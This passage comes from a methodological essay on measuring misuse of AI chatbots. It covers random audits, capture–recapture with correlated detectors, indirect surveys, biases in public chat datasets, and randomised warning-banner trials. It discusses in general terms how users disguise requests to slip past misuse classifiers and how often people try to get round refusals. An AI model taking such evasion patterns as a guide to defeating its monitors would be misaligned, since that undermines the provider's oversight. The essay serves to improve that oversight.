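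If reviewers find no misuse, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations they read. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, uses this rule for failures to offer help to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the results of the automated checks. A sample of that size can put the upper limit no lower than 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 conversations in a million.

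A provider can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of work by reviewing every flag and drawing the random sample only from unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers confirm 1,100 flags and then find 4 cases in a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations. That rate implies about 800 cases among all 997,902 unflagged conversations, for a total of about 1,900, with an interval from 1,300 to 3,100. Even a very small sample can reveal that a classifier misses a lot. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports mistreatment in 4 (14 per cent) of 29 messages that neither of its two detectors had flagged. The interval runs from 5.5 to 30.6 per cent, which is reason to worry about the detectors but too wide a range to correct their figures with any confidence.

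Staff should fix the size of an audit before they start. Ordinary intervals around an estimate are not designed for checking after each batch and stopping when the result looks clear. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time contained it at every check in only about 54 per cent of runs. A wider kind of interval, which allows for repeated checks, contained it at every check in 99.5 per cent of runs.

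#### What reviewers miss

The disguises that fool the classifier can also fool reviewers. If reviewers recognise all plain misuse but only 40 per cent of disguised misuse, they will find on average 7 of the 10 cases in the first month's sample and about 5 of the 10 in the second month's. The audit would be biased in the same way as the flags, but less severely.

Careful reviewers miss faults even when nobody is disguising them. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations with the ordering chatbot. One marked 15 as faulty and the other marked 9, with 8 marked by both. They disagreed about another 8, and 7 of those contained a real fault that one reviewer had overlooked.

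A provider can estimate how much misuse its reviewers miss by mixing known disguised cases into the audit without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Reviewers should also be able to see the rest of the account each conversation came from. Even so, the audit gives only a lower limit for misuse spread over many accounts.

### Reading more from suspicious accounts

Reviewers in a random audit spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. Pinterest reduces this waste by giving posts with more views and higher risk scores a better chance of selection. It then weights each selected post in inverse proportion to that chance, so the uneven selection does not distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling with risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Because the risk score affects only which posts are selected, the estimate does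 not rely on it to determine which posts are violations.

Suppose a chat service has a million conversations containing 2,000 cases of misuse. Accounts that look suspicious produced 100,000 of the conversations, which contain 1,600 of the cases. The other 900,000 conversations contain the remaining 400. The provider can review 5,000 conversations.

| How reviewers divide 5,000 reviews | Misuse they find on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
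|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | 10 | 632 |
| 2,000 suspicious, 3,000 others | 33 | 446 |
| 4,000 suspicious, 1,000 others | 64 | 632 |

The last division finds six times as much misuse as a random audit, but its estimate is no more precise. With only 1,000 reviews for the other accounts, each one represents 900 conversations. Most of the time reviewers will find no misuse in those accounts, and the estimate will be around 1,600. Each case they do find adds 900 to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation, where very heavy weighting produced a sample that was one-fifth violations but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did.

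Weighted audits are more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when users disguise misuse. If half of the 1,600 cases moved to accounts that don't look suspicious, the middle division in the table would still give the right total on average, so the move would not look like a fall in misuse. Its standard error would rise from 446 to 632, however, and it would lose its advantage over a random audit. When Dobi and colleagues made their risk scores much less accurate, the intervals grew by 63 per cent, but the estimates stayed within 0.3 per cent of the truth on average. Weighted audits work only if every conversation has some chance of selection, because reviewers who read nothing from accounts with low scores will miss the users whose disguise worked best.

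The provider must also keep the weights. Without them, 33 cases in 5,000 reviews would give a prevalence of 0.66 per cent, more than three times the true figure. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real conversations, avoids this mistake by calculating rates only from messages sampled in proportion to the traffic, not from those selected for a particular feature.

How the provider defines a suspicious account affects which accounts the audit reaches. Ranking accounts by their number of flagged replies favours busy accounts over ones that people soon abandon. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compares this ranking with one based on the proportion of each account's replies that were flagged. The 25 accounts with the most flagged replies produced 76 per cent of all flagged replies, but the 25 with the highest proportion had a flag rate about 1.85 times as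 high in data that the researchers had set aside.

### Using two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, can also estimate how much misuse two detectors have both missed:

estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

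If detector B finds half of the cases detector A found, the formula assumes that B also finds half of the cases A missed. This holds only if the detectors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to miss a case that A missed than any other case.

Disguise violates this assumption. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90 per cent of 1,000 plain cases and 20 per cent of 1,000 disguised ones, and that within each group their misses are unrelated. Each finds 1,100 cases, and both find 850 (810 plain and 40 disguised). The formula gives 1,100 × 1,100 / 850, or about 1,424. The classifiers have already found 1,350 different cases between them, so the estimate adds only 74 of the 650 they missed. If the disguised share rises to four fifths, the estimate drops to 1,192, again with no change in the actual total of 2,000.

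Applying the formula to plain and disguised misuse separately would give the correct figure of 1,000 for each. But reviewers would have to sort the cases reliably, and real disguises vary so much that both classifiers would still miss some.

Two language models are especially likely to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers gave three language models 84 cases that another kind of model had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with the roughly 121 the researchers expected. Neither study concerned misuse, but both make it doubtful that a second classifier of the same kind would miss different cases.

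The counts cannot reveal how dependent the detectors are, because the cases that both missed are exactly what nobody has seen. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, therefore replace the assumption of independence with a range. They measure dependence by an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent detectors and higher if they tend to catch the same cases. With two detectors,

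cases missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the example, the estimated number of cases both detectors missed is 73.5 times the odds ratio. If the analyst allows an odds ratio anywhere from 1 to 10, the estimated total lies between 1,424 and 2,085, ignoring chance error. The true odds ratio is 8.8, which is higher than many analysts would think to allow. Detectors that share blind spots have an odds ratio above 1, so the ordinary estimate, which assumes a ratio of 1, is best read as a lower limit.

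#### A second source that fails differently

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on AI agents whose actions were sometimes missing from the logs. When the estimate used only two logs that tended to lose records at the same time, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run raised this to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems, and counting them all as failures would make it 269 of 300. The method also failed in several simulations without any sign of failure in the results, for example when the logs were more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final record could not show.

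For misuse, the counterpart of that final record is evidence that doesn't depend on reading conversations, such as reports from victims, other companies or the police. Victims can still complain when the misuse was disguised well enough to get past a classifier. But outside reports over-represent misuse that harms somebody who notices, and an analyst has to match each report to an account, which is difficult when a victim knows only a false name on a dating app.

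A random audit can also serve as the second source. According to *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), choosing the second sample at random is one way to make the two sources independent by design. If reviewers find 10 cases in the audit and the classifier had flagged 5 of them, its sensitivity is about 50 per cent, and its 1,100 confirmed cases imply a total of 2,200. With only 10 cases, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent and the total from about 1,350 to 5,900, which is a wider interval than the audit gives alone. Combining the two becomes useful once audits over several months have found enough cases. The total will still be too low if reviewers miss the same disguised cases as the classifier.

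### Asking users indirectly

Surveys could in principle measure misuse that never looks suspicious in a log, but people have good reason to lie about it. Indirect questions protect respondents by making it impossible to tell what any one person has done.

In a list experiment, researchers divide people into two groups at random. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless activities, and each person reports only how many they have done. The other group sees the same list with a sensitive item added, such as giving a chatbot a false reason to get an answer. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second averages 2.1, about 10 per cent of people have done the sensitive thing.

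In randomised response, each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" regardless, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. If 55 per cent say "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin and the other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 10 per cent. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, for a test with 100 per cent sensitivity and 50 per cent specificity, but here the researchers choose the error rates, so they don't have to measure them.

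The noise that protects people also makes rare behaviour hard to measure. With 10,000 people tossing coins, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take nearly 4 million people, and that margin would still be half of a prevalence of 0.2 per cent. A list experiment would need around 15 million people for the same margin if their counts typically vary by about one item.

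Small departures from the instructions also matter. If 2 per cent of the people who get heads refuse to say "yes" because it feels like a confession, the estimate falls by 2 points, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be estimated as zero. People who distrust the provider may not believe the method protects them, especially if the question appears inside the chat service that monitors them. A list does not protect people to whom every item applies, because the highest possible count reveals their answer. People who use a service for crime are presumably the least likely to take part in a survey about it.

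Indirect questions are therefore better suited to common behaviour. A provider could ask how many users have reworded a request after a refusal, given a false reason, or dropped a question because someone might read it. The answers would help show whether a monitoring notice had made ordinary users more guarded. The provider could not use them as the disguised share in the Rogan–Gladen correction, because that share concerns only misuse conversations, and many users who reword a question mean no harm.

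### What a published figure should state

A prevalence figure needs a unit, a period and a definition of misuse. It should come with the number of flags, the classifier's version, its sensitivity to plain misuse and to disguised misuse, and the dates when that sensitivity was tested. If there was an audit, readers also need to know how many conversations the reviewers read, how they chose them, how many cases of misuse they found and how many conversations they could not decide on.

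The provider should also say which conversations it left out, such as those that users had deleted or that it never stored. Omissions can directly affect estimates of how much misuse is disguised. When Anthropic shared data about Claude conversations with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR, it redacted or removed groups of conversations that made up about 3 to 4 per cent of those it had reviewed. It redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, but left in most of what they had attempted. This was a sensible precaution, but it would make any estimate of disguised misuse from the data too low.

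For the first month of the invented service, a usable statement might read:

Of 1,000,000 conversations in March, the classifier (version 7) flagged 2,098, and reviewers confirmed 1,100 as misuse. In tests that month, it caught 90 per cent of plain misuse and 20 per cent of disguised misuse. These figures imply a prevalence between 0.12 per cent, if all misuse was plain, and 0.55 per cent, if all of it was disguised. Reviewers also read 5,000 conversations chosen at random and found 10 cases, which implies 0.10 to 0.37 per cent after allowing for sampling error, if they recognised every case. In a trial with known examples, they recognised only 40 per cent of disguised misuse, so the true figure may be higher. Both estimates exclude deleted conversations.

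If the provider publishes a second figure after monitoring changes, it should measure both sensitivities again and repeat the audit in the same way. Otherwise, it should say that the two figures cannot be used to tell whether misuse fell.

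## Comparing logs collected under different observation

Audits and correction formulas work on one log at a time. To learn how being watched affects users, a researcher could instead compare several logs whose users had different knowledge of who would read their conversations. If misuse is rarer among people who agreed to publication than among people who never thought about readers, knowing that others would read their conversations may be the reason, but the two groups may also differ in many other ways. Researchers have had more success with this kind of comparison in hospitals, where they could keep nearly everything else the same.

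### Hand-washing with and without an auditor

Hospitals check whether staff clean their hands by sending auditors onto wards, where the staff can see them. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) supplemented the auditors' counts with an electronic system. For eight months, it recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units and tracked where the auditors were.

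Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour. Dispensers out of sight at the same time averaged 1.48 uses an hour, and the dispensers in sight had averaged 1.07 the week before, so neither a busy hour nor a busy corridor explains the difference. In the last few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50. Inside patients' rooms, the rate didn't change significantly.

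*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo. A human observer judged that staff cleaned their hands on 64.7 per cent of the occasions that required it, while an electronic system gave 70.6 per cent for the same period. With no observer present, the electronic figure was 40.3 per cent. The drop is convincing because the electronic system counted in the same way with and without an observer. The two methods differed by only about 6 points, so the choice of method explains little of the drop. The time of day may explain some of it, because the system ran 24 hours a day.

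Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, controlled for the time of day by comparing the same rooms at the same hours on days with and without an observer. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff cleaned their hands 2.56 times per patient with an observer present and 1.37 times without one. The rate fell back as soon as the observer left. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that the effect disappeared within about an hour after the auditor left.

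These studies don't provide a standard correction for the effect of observation. In the study by Rahe and colleagues, a student observer recorded 70 per cent adherence, which they reduce by 24 per cent to get 53 per cent. The hourly averages they report, 3.9 and 2.6, imply a reduction of a third, which would give about 47 per cent. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit, so the correction also depends on who is observing.

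The effect of observation also depends on who is being watched. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) matched observations by people staff knew were observers with observations by students who watched secretly.

| Staff | Cleaned their hands, open observer | Cleaned their hands, secret observer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
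| Physicians | 68% | 57% |

The open observers would have chosen the physicians for more training, but according to the secret observers, the nurses were slightly worse. A provider comparing misuse between two groups of users could likewise misjudge which group is worse if one reacts more strongly to monitoring.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. Hospital staff see the auditor come and go, whereas chatbot users see no observer and are monitored all the time. More importantly, the conversation log is used both to observe users, as the auditor does, and to measure their behavior, as the dispenser does. A dispenser counts the same way whether or not staff feel watched, but a misuse classifier may miss more when users start to disguise their requests.

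### What the AI sources contain

The two best-known public datasets are now mainly of historical interest because the models they cover are old. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website in return for permission to publish the conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a free site where people could try and compare 25 models.

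Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. People wrote most of the conversations in the resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, before anyone asked for them. The researchers argue that this makes the dataset more natural than WildChat, whose users knew in advance that others would see what they typed.

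Companies have the largest logs. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot that gave outside research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR the results of analyses of about 250,000 conversations each. Surveys don't use logs. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked British users whether they had tried to get a chatbot to do something it had refused.

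| Source | What users knew | Who took part | What is missing | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 | They agreed to collection, then again to publication, before they could chat | Anyone online, with no account or fee | Names and other personal details | 10.46% of user messages toxic |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | They accepted terms of use that allowed release | People trying out models, with no account or fee | Conversations with personal details | 5.4% of conversations flagged as unsafe |
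| InVivoGPT, 2022–26 | Mostly nothing about the research when they typed | Paid volunteers with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days | Probably chats they had deleted | None, as the researchers coded other things |
| Anthropic's pilot, 2026 | Not the sampling dates, which Anthropic published afterwards | Consumer accounts, but no business or API customers | Small groups of conversations and descriptions of how users evaded safeguards | None that Anthropic considers reliable |
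| UK survey, 2024 | They were answering researchers anonymously | 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly | People who failed quality checks | About 28% had tried to get round a refusal |

None of the figures in the last column measures misuse as providers define it, and no two of them measure the same thing.

### Who takes part

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on several datasets. It flagged 6.05 per cent of user messages in WildChat, 3.08 per cent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16 per cent in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share through a browser extension. The LMSYS sample had only 1,000 examples, so its figure could be off by about a percentage point, which is too little to change the order.

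WildChat had about twice as much toxic content as LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though its users received a much plainer warning, which suggests that being watched was not the main influence on these figures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the WildChat site attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that required registration. Links to the site had also circulated on Reddit, which may have brought in more people from particular communities there. Some users sent the same request many times. One prompt for getting erotic stories out of the model appears 3,903 times in the data but came from only 211 users.

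The WildChat users had agreed to publication but hadn't given their names. Someone who doesn't mind strangers reading an anonymous story may be much more careful with an account that is in their own name and that the provider can close. The WildChat figures therefore can't show that monitoring notices don't work.

LMSYS-Chat-1M shows that flagged rates can vary widely under the same observation. Everyone used the same site under the same terms, and Zheng and colleagues applied the same classifier to every conversation. Yet 2.3 per cent of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo had a flagged user message, compared with 5.0 per cent for GPT-4 and 22.8 per cent for Vicuna-33B, an open model. Vicuna-33B also gave flagged replies in 6,721 conversations, so people who wanted such replies may have chosen it to get them. The range across these models is wider than the gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

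The site's purpose also matters. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* describes these conversations as evaluation sessions that contain many hostile and explicit prompts, especially near the start. People testing a model may ask for something forbidden just to see what happens. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk.

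The obvious explanation for ShareGPT's very low figure is that few people share conversations that embarrass them. But choosing what to share can also make a topic look more common. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used the same method to find political content in three collections. It appeared in 3.3 per cent of conversations in WildChat, 3.9 per cent in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 18.7 per cent in *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of conversations that users had made public. People apparently like to share their political conversations. Zu warns against treating any of the three figures as an estimate for AI users in general.

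Donated histories avoid some of these problems, since most of the conversations took place before the donors heard of the study. But people can decline to donate, and someone who uses ChatGPT for fraud is unlikely to share the evidence for a five-dollar payment. The requirement of 90 days' activity also excludes throwaway accounts, such as those of the malware developer who used each account for one conversation. Company data can have the same gap. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which used Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, left out users with fewer than five conversations, which made sense for a study of regular users but would be a bad rule for a study of misuse.

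Even a larger donated sample may contain few offenders. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid American volunteers. At the rate of one offender in 500 assumed earlier, about five of these volunteers would be offenders, even if offenders were as willing as anyone else to donate.

The AI Observatory, a 2026 project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, is meant to provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies. According to Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, it combines 24,521 conversations by 5,000 users from seven datasets, all collected with consent. Combining the datasets makes the sample bigger, but all seven leave out people who would never let a researcher see their chats.

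### What is removed and what is counted

Dataset publishers often remove material that a misuse analyst would want. *sharetrawl*, a weekly collection of publicly shared chats, says that other public datasets often remove harmful replies and are 6 to 12 months behind current use. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in their dataset so that researchers could study them. An analyst who compared this dataset with a cleaned one could mistake the effect of the cleaning for an effect of observation.

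In Anthropic's pilot, the researchers did not see any conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and software grouped similar answers into clusters. According to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic protected privacy by dropping clusters with too few conversations or accounts, or merging them with others. This can hide rare misuse. The redactions mentioned in the previous section were an additional step.

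| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages are small for a study of how people work with Claude, but they would be a serious problem for a study of misuse. If misuse made up 0.2 per cent of conversations, all of it could be in the redacted clusters, which hold several times that many conversations. Anthropic also removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

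The remaining clusters can make harm look more common than it is. Claude is instructed to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic says Claude also tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", even harmless conversations will go into a cluster that describes a problem. Anthropic says such names "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms", and recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-category classifiers instead.

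The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic also found that some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's logs. Researchers comparing the two sources therefore have to check their method's accuracy on each.

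The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of dataset. In WildChat, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46 per cent of messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.73 per cent. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. But toxicity is a poor measure of misuse. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5 per cent were sexual, and much of that was probably harmless fiction. Misuse can also be non-toxic, such as a polite request to tidy up a tool for breaking into security cameras.

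Company usage studies often have a different purpose. In OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues sorted conversations by what people wanted from them. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) puts the dataset at about a million conversations, and Zu reports that practical guidance, information and writing made up 77 to 80 per cent of use. A scammer's request to translate a love letter would be counted under writing. The Stanford study in Anthropic's pilot, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), likewise sorted 249,834 conversations by features such as the task, the user's role and friction with Claude. These studies don't report a share of misuse, but that doesn't mean they found none.

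The UK survey instead measures how many regular chatbot users say they have tried to get round a refusal. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults but asked about refusals only if they used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 231 (28 per cent) had tried at least once to get the chatbot to produce something it had refused. If nobody else had tried, that rate among regular users would equal about a tenth of all the adults screened. Among people who had met a refusal, about two thirds had tried to get round it.

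Most of these people may have been doing nothing wrong. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits or wanting particular information as a reason. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey question also covered a person's whole history, whereas WildChat's rate is a share of messages. Someone who tried once and then sent a thousand ordinary messages counts fully in the survey but barely affects a message rate. The gap between 28 and 10.46 per cent is therefore not evidence of what people hide when their chats are recorded.

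### A comparison that would isolate observation

Leaving false alarms aside, the rate of misuse in a log is roughly

recorded rate = rate if nobody felt watched × share still written when watched × share left after filtering × share recognised

All four terms can differ between two sources, but only the second directly measures whether people write less misuse because someone is watching. In the invented example below, a notice halves misuse on service B, but B still looks worse than service A, which has no notice.

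| | Service A, no notice | Service B, notice |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse if nobody felt watched | 0.50% | 2.00% |
| Share still written | 100% | 50% |
| Share left after filtering | 100% | 90% |
| Share recognised by the classifier | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded misuse | 0.40% | 0.72% |

To isolate the effect of observation, service B would have to show the notice to a randomly chosen half of its users. Both halves would have to use the same model during the same weeks, and the provider would have to log, filter and classify their conversations identically. The recorded rate would be 1.44 per cent without the notice and 0.72 per cent with it. The first and third terms would be the same for both groups, apart from chance, and would cancel out.

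The fourth term may still differ, because random assignment doesn't stop people from disguising their requests. If the classifier recognised only 40 per cent of the remaining misuse in the group with the notice, the recorded rate there would be 0.36 per cent, and misuse would appear to have fallen by three quarters instead of half. The provider would therefore have to measure the classifier's sensitivity separately in each group.

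WildChat's consent screen couldn't serve as the notice in such an experiment, because anyone who refused to agree couldn't use the site. The users who remained would no longer be a random half. The provider would have to let people continue without agreeing to the notice, and count those who left anyway in the group they were assigned to.

Researchers without access to a company's systems could run a smaller version with donated histories. They could collect people's past conversations and tell a random half that they will also ask for their conversations from the next three months. They would ask the other half for the same thing, but only after the three months are over. Some people in each group would refuse the second request, possibly for different reasons, so some of the selection problem would return. The experiment could show whether people ask less about health or politics when they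 expect a researcher to read their chats. It would reveal little about misuse, because a few hundred donors would include hardly any offenders, and a researcher is much less threatening than a company that can call the police.

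## Testing whether a visible warning reduces misuse

Researchers have run randomised trials of visible warnings on decoy pornography sites and on computers set up to be hacked, and British police have tried warning people who want to buy cyberattacks. Some of these warnings had large effects and others almost none. Deterrence theory helps explain the difference.

### What deterrence theory predicts

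Deterrence theory, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, treats an offender as someone who weighs what an offence would bring against what it might cost. In its simplest form, a person offends if

gain > perceived chance of being caught × penalty

The chance of being caught seems to deter people more than the severity of the penalty, although under this formula doubling either should have the same effect. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for an effect of certainty was far more consistent than the evidence for an effect of severity, and that almost all the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of being caught. This is possibly because people who feel sure they will get away with an offence have no reason to think about the penalty.

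A monitoring notice can change only what users believe about their chance of being caught, not the chance itself, so it should have little effect on people who already assume that someone reads everything. It could even reassure some of them. The interviewee who thought questions about abortion went straight to the authorities might relax after reading that staff see only flagged conversations.

The theory also allows for people who continue offending but take more care. CrimeSolutions, a website on which the US Department of Justice rates crime-prevention programmes, calls this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change their behaviour to make detection and punishment less likely. They might commit fewer or shorter offences, or hide them better. Chatbot users would hide misuse by disguising their requests, so a notice that works partly by restrictive deterrence could make the remaining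 misuse harder to find.

### Warnings on decoy websites

The strongest evidence that warnings work comes from Australia. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) set up a men's fitness website as a decoy. It carried a fake advertisement for pornography with performers said to be just above the legal age, a legal stand-in for sexual images of children. When people clicked on the advertisement, software randomly sent 100 of them straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site and showed the other 319 one of four full-screen warnings first. None of them knew they were in an experiment. The researchers measured whether each person then clicked "enter".

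*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the "barely legal" advertisement again and compared a threatening message with two therapeutic ones.

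| Trial | Message | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Police may use internet addresses to track users | 81 | About 50% |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | The same, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
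| 2024 | None | 100 | About 75% |
| 2024 | One threatening and two therapeutic messages | 374 | 35–47% |

The 2021 trial allows a rough comparison of certainty and severity. The message about tracking was about the chance of being identified, the other was about the law and arrest, and they worked about equally well. This is only weak evidence against Nagin's conclusion. With groups of 81 and 99, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, and a threat of arrest also implies that someone might get caught. Therapeutic messages also worked in 2024, so fear of the police can't be the only reason people turn back.

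The interruption itself may have put some people off. Those who saw a warning could turn back either there or at the entrance page, while the others could turn back only at the entrance page. The least effective message in 2021, one of two about harm to viewers or performers, also filled the screen. Of the people who saw it, 38 per cent turned back, compared with 27 per cent of those who saw no warning. If the interruption caused all of that 11-point difference, it would account for up to half of the effect of the two legal warnings. The groups are too small to measure its share precisely.

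The warnings seem to have worked mainly on people who weren't very determined. In 2022, 45 per cent of those who saw the text warning went no further. Of those who continued to the entrance page, 78 per cent clicked "enter", compared with 64 per cent of those who reached it without a warning. A notice on a chatbot may likewise deter the merely curious and leave a smaller but more committed group of offenders.

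A major advantage of measuring clicks rather than chatbot misuse is that people can't reword a click to hide their intent. But a click is a single decision made seconds after the warning. The researchers didn't follow people afterwards, so the trials can't show whether anyone who turned back stayed away from such material the next day. The visitors also had little to lose by turning back, unlike a fraudster who relies on a chatbot for work.

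### A warning on a real website

In February 2021 Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the United Kingdom whose searches matched a list of terms linked to sexual images of children. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that referred them to an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the results up to August 2023.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered the warning |
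|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot switched off for most of the month | 0.088% |

The rate fell by a fifth after the chatbot arrived and rose by about 9 per cent when it was switched off, which suggests the chatbot had some effect. But Pornhub had also reworded the warning twice in the preceding weeks, so July 2023 differed from July 2022 in two ways. When the chatbot returned in August, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate in the original warning-only period, though that comparison uses only a few weeks of data. Nobody randomised who saw what, and because the evaluators had no data from before the first warning, they couldn't measure its effect by itself.

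These figures are flag rates, which count searches that match a list of terms. A user who works out which words trigger the warning can try others. Some of the listed terms were also ambiguous, so a fall in the rate may partly reflect harmless users choosing their words more carefully.

Scanlan and colleagues also report that 82 per cent of the 2.18 million browsing sessions with a warning had only one, and suggest that many of these users stopped. But a session is the history attached to one browser cookie, which private browsing can break up. Someone who searched in a new private window every night would look like a series of people who each stopped after one warning. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that they counted some people more than once and that some users may have gone to other sites.

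Sessions that opened with a forbidden search contained 80 per cent fewer searches than those in which the first warning came later, but about the same number of videos. Their users may have switched to legal material or looked for the same thing by browsing instead of typing, and search data can't distinguish the two.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which helped develop the chatbot, says in its summary, *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, that the chatbot "has led to a decrease" in searches. But the evaluation itself says that several factors may have contributed. It also reports that the impact weakened over time, especially after the first three months. Users may have grown used to the message, and Scanlan and colleagues suggest changing its appearance from time to time.

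Warnings that appear after a flag also reach people who meant no harm. One user told the chatbot the search had been an accident. Some callers to the helpline feared they were on a watch list or would go to jail, while others wanted staff to remove the warning so they could carry on.

### Banners on computers under attack

The warnings worded most like a monitoring notice come from experiments on hackers. Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, connected computers to an American university's network and waited for people to break in. They then showed some intruders, but not others, a banner saying that unauthorised use was forbidden, that the system recorded activity and that the university might give evidence to the police.

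The first of their two experiments involved 86 computers, 42 of them with the banner. Intruders who saw it were no more likely to leave within five seconds and came back just as often, but their visits were shorter. The second experiment, with 502 computers, showed the same pattern. In a separate analysis that CrimeSolutions describes, Testa and colleagues (2017) found that the banner did not significantly affect whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions. This analysis also involved 502 computers and may be of the second experiment, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

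*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter message that only announced continuous surveillance. The researchers varied the banner and the surveillance software separately across 660 computers, so some had both, some had one and some had neither. Overall, intruders were as likely to type commands on their first visit with the banner as without it. A provider could use the same design to separate the effect of knowing about monitoring from any effect of the monitoring system itself.

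Wilson and colleagues found fewer commands with the banner during longer first visits, which they call modest support for restrictive deterrence. This finding should be read cautiously because the banner may affect how long people stay. If it drives some intruders out early, those who stay long with the banner are no longer comparable with those who stay long without it, even though the banner was assigned at random.

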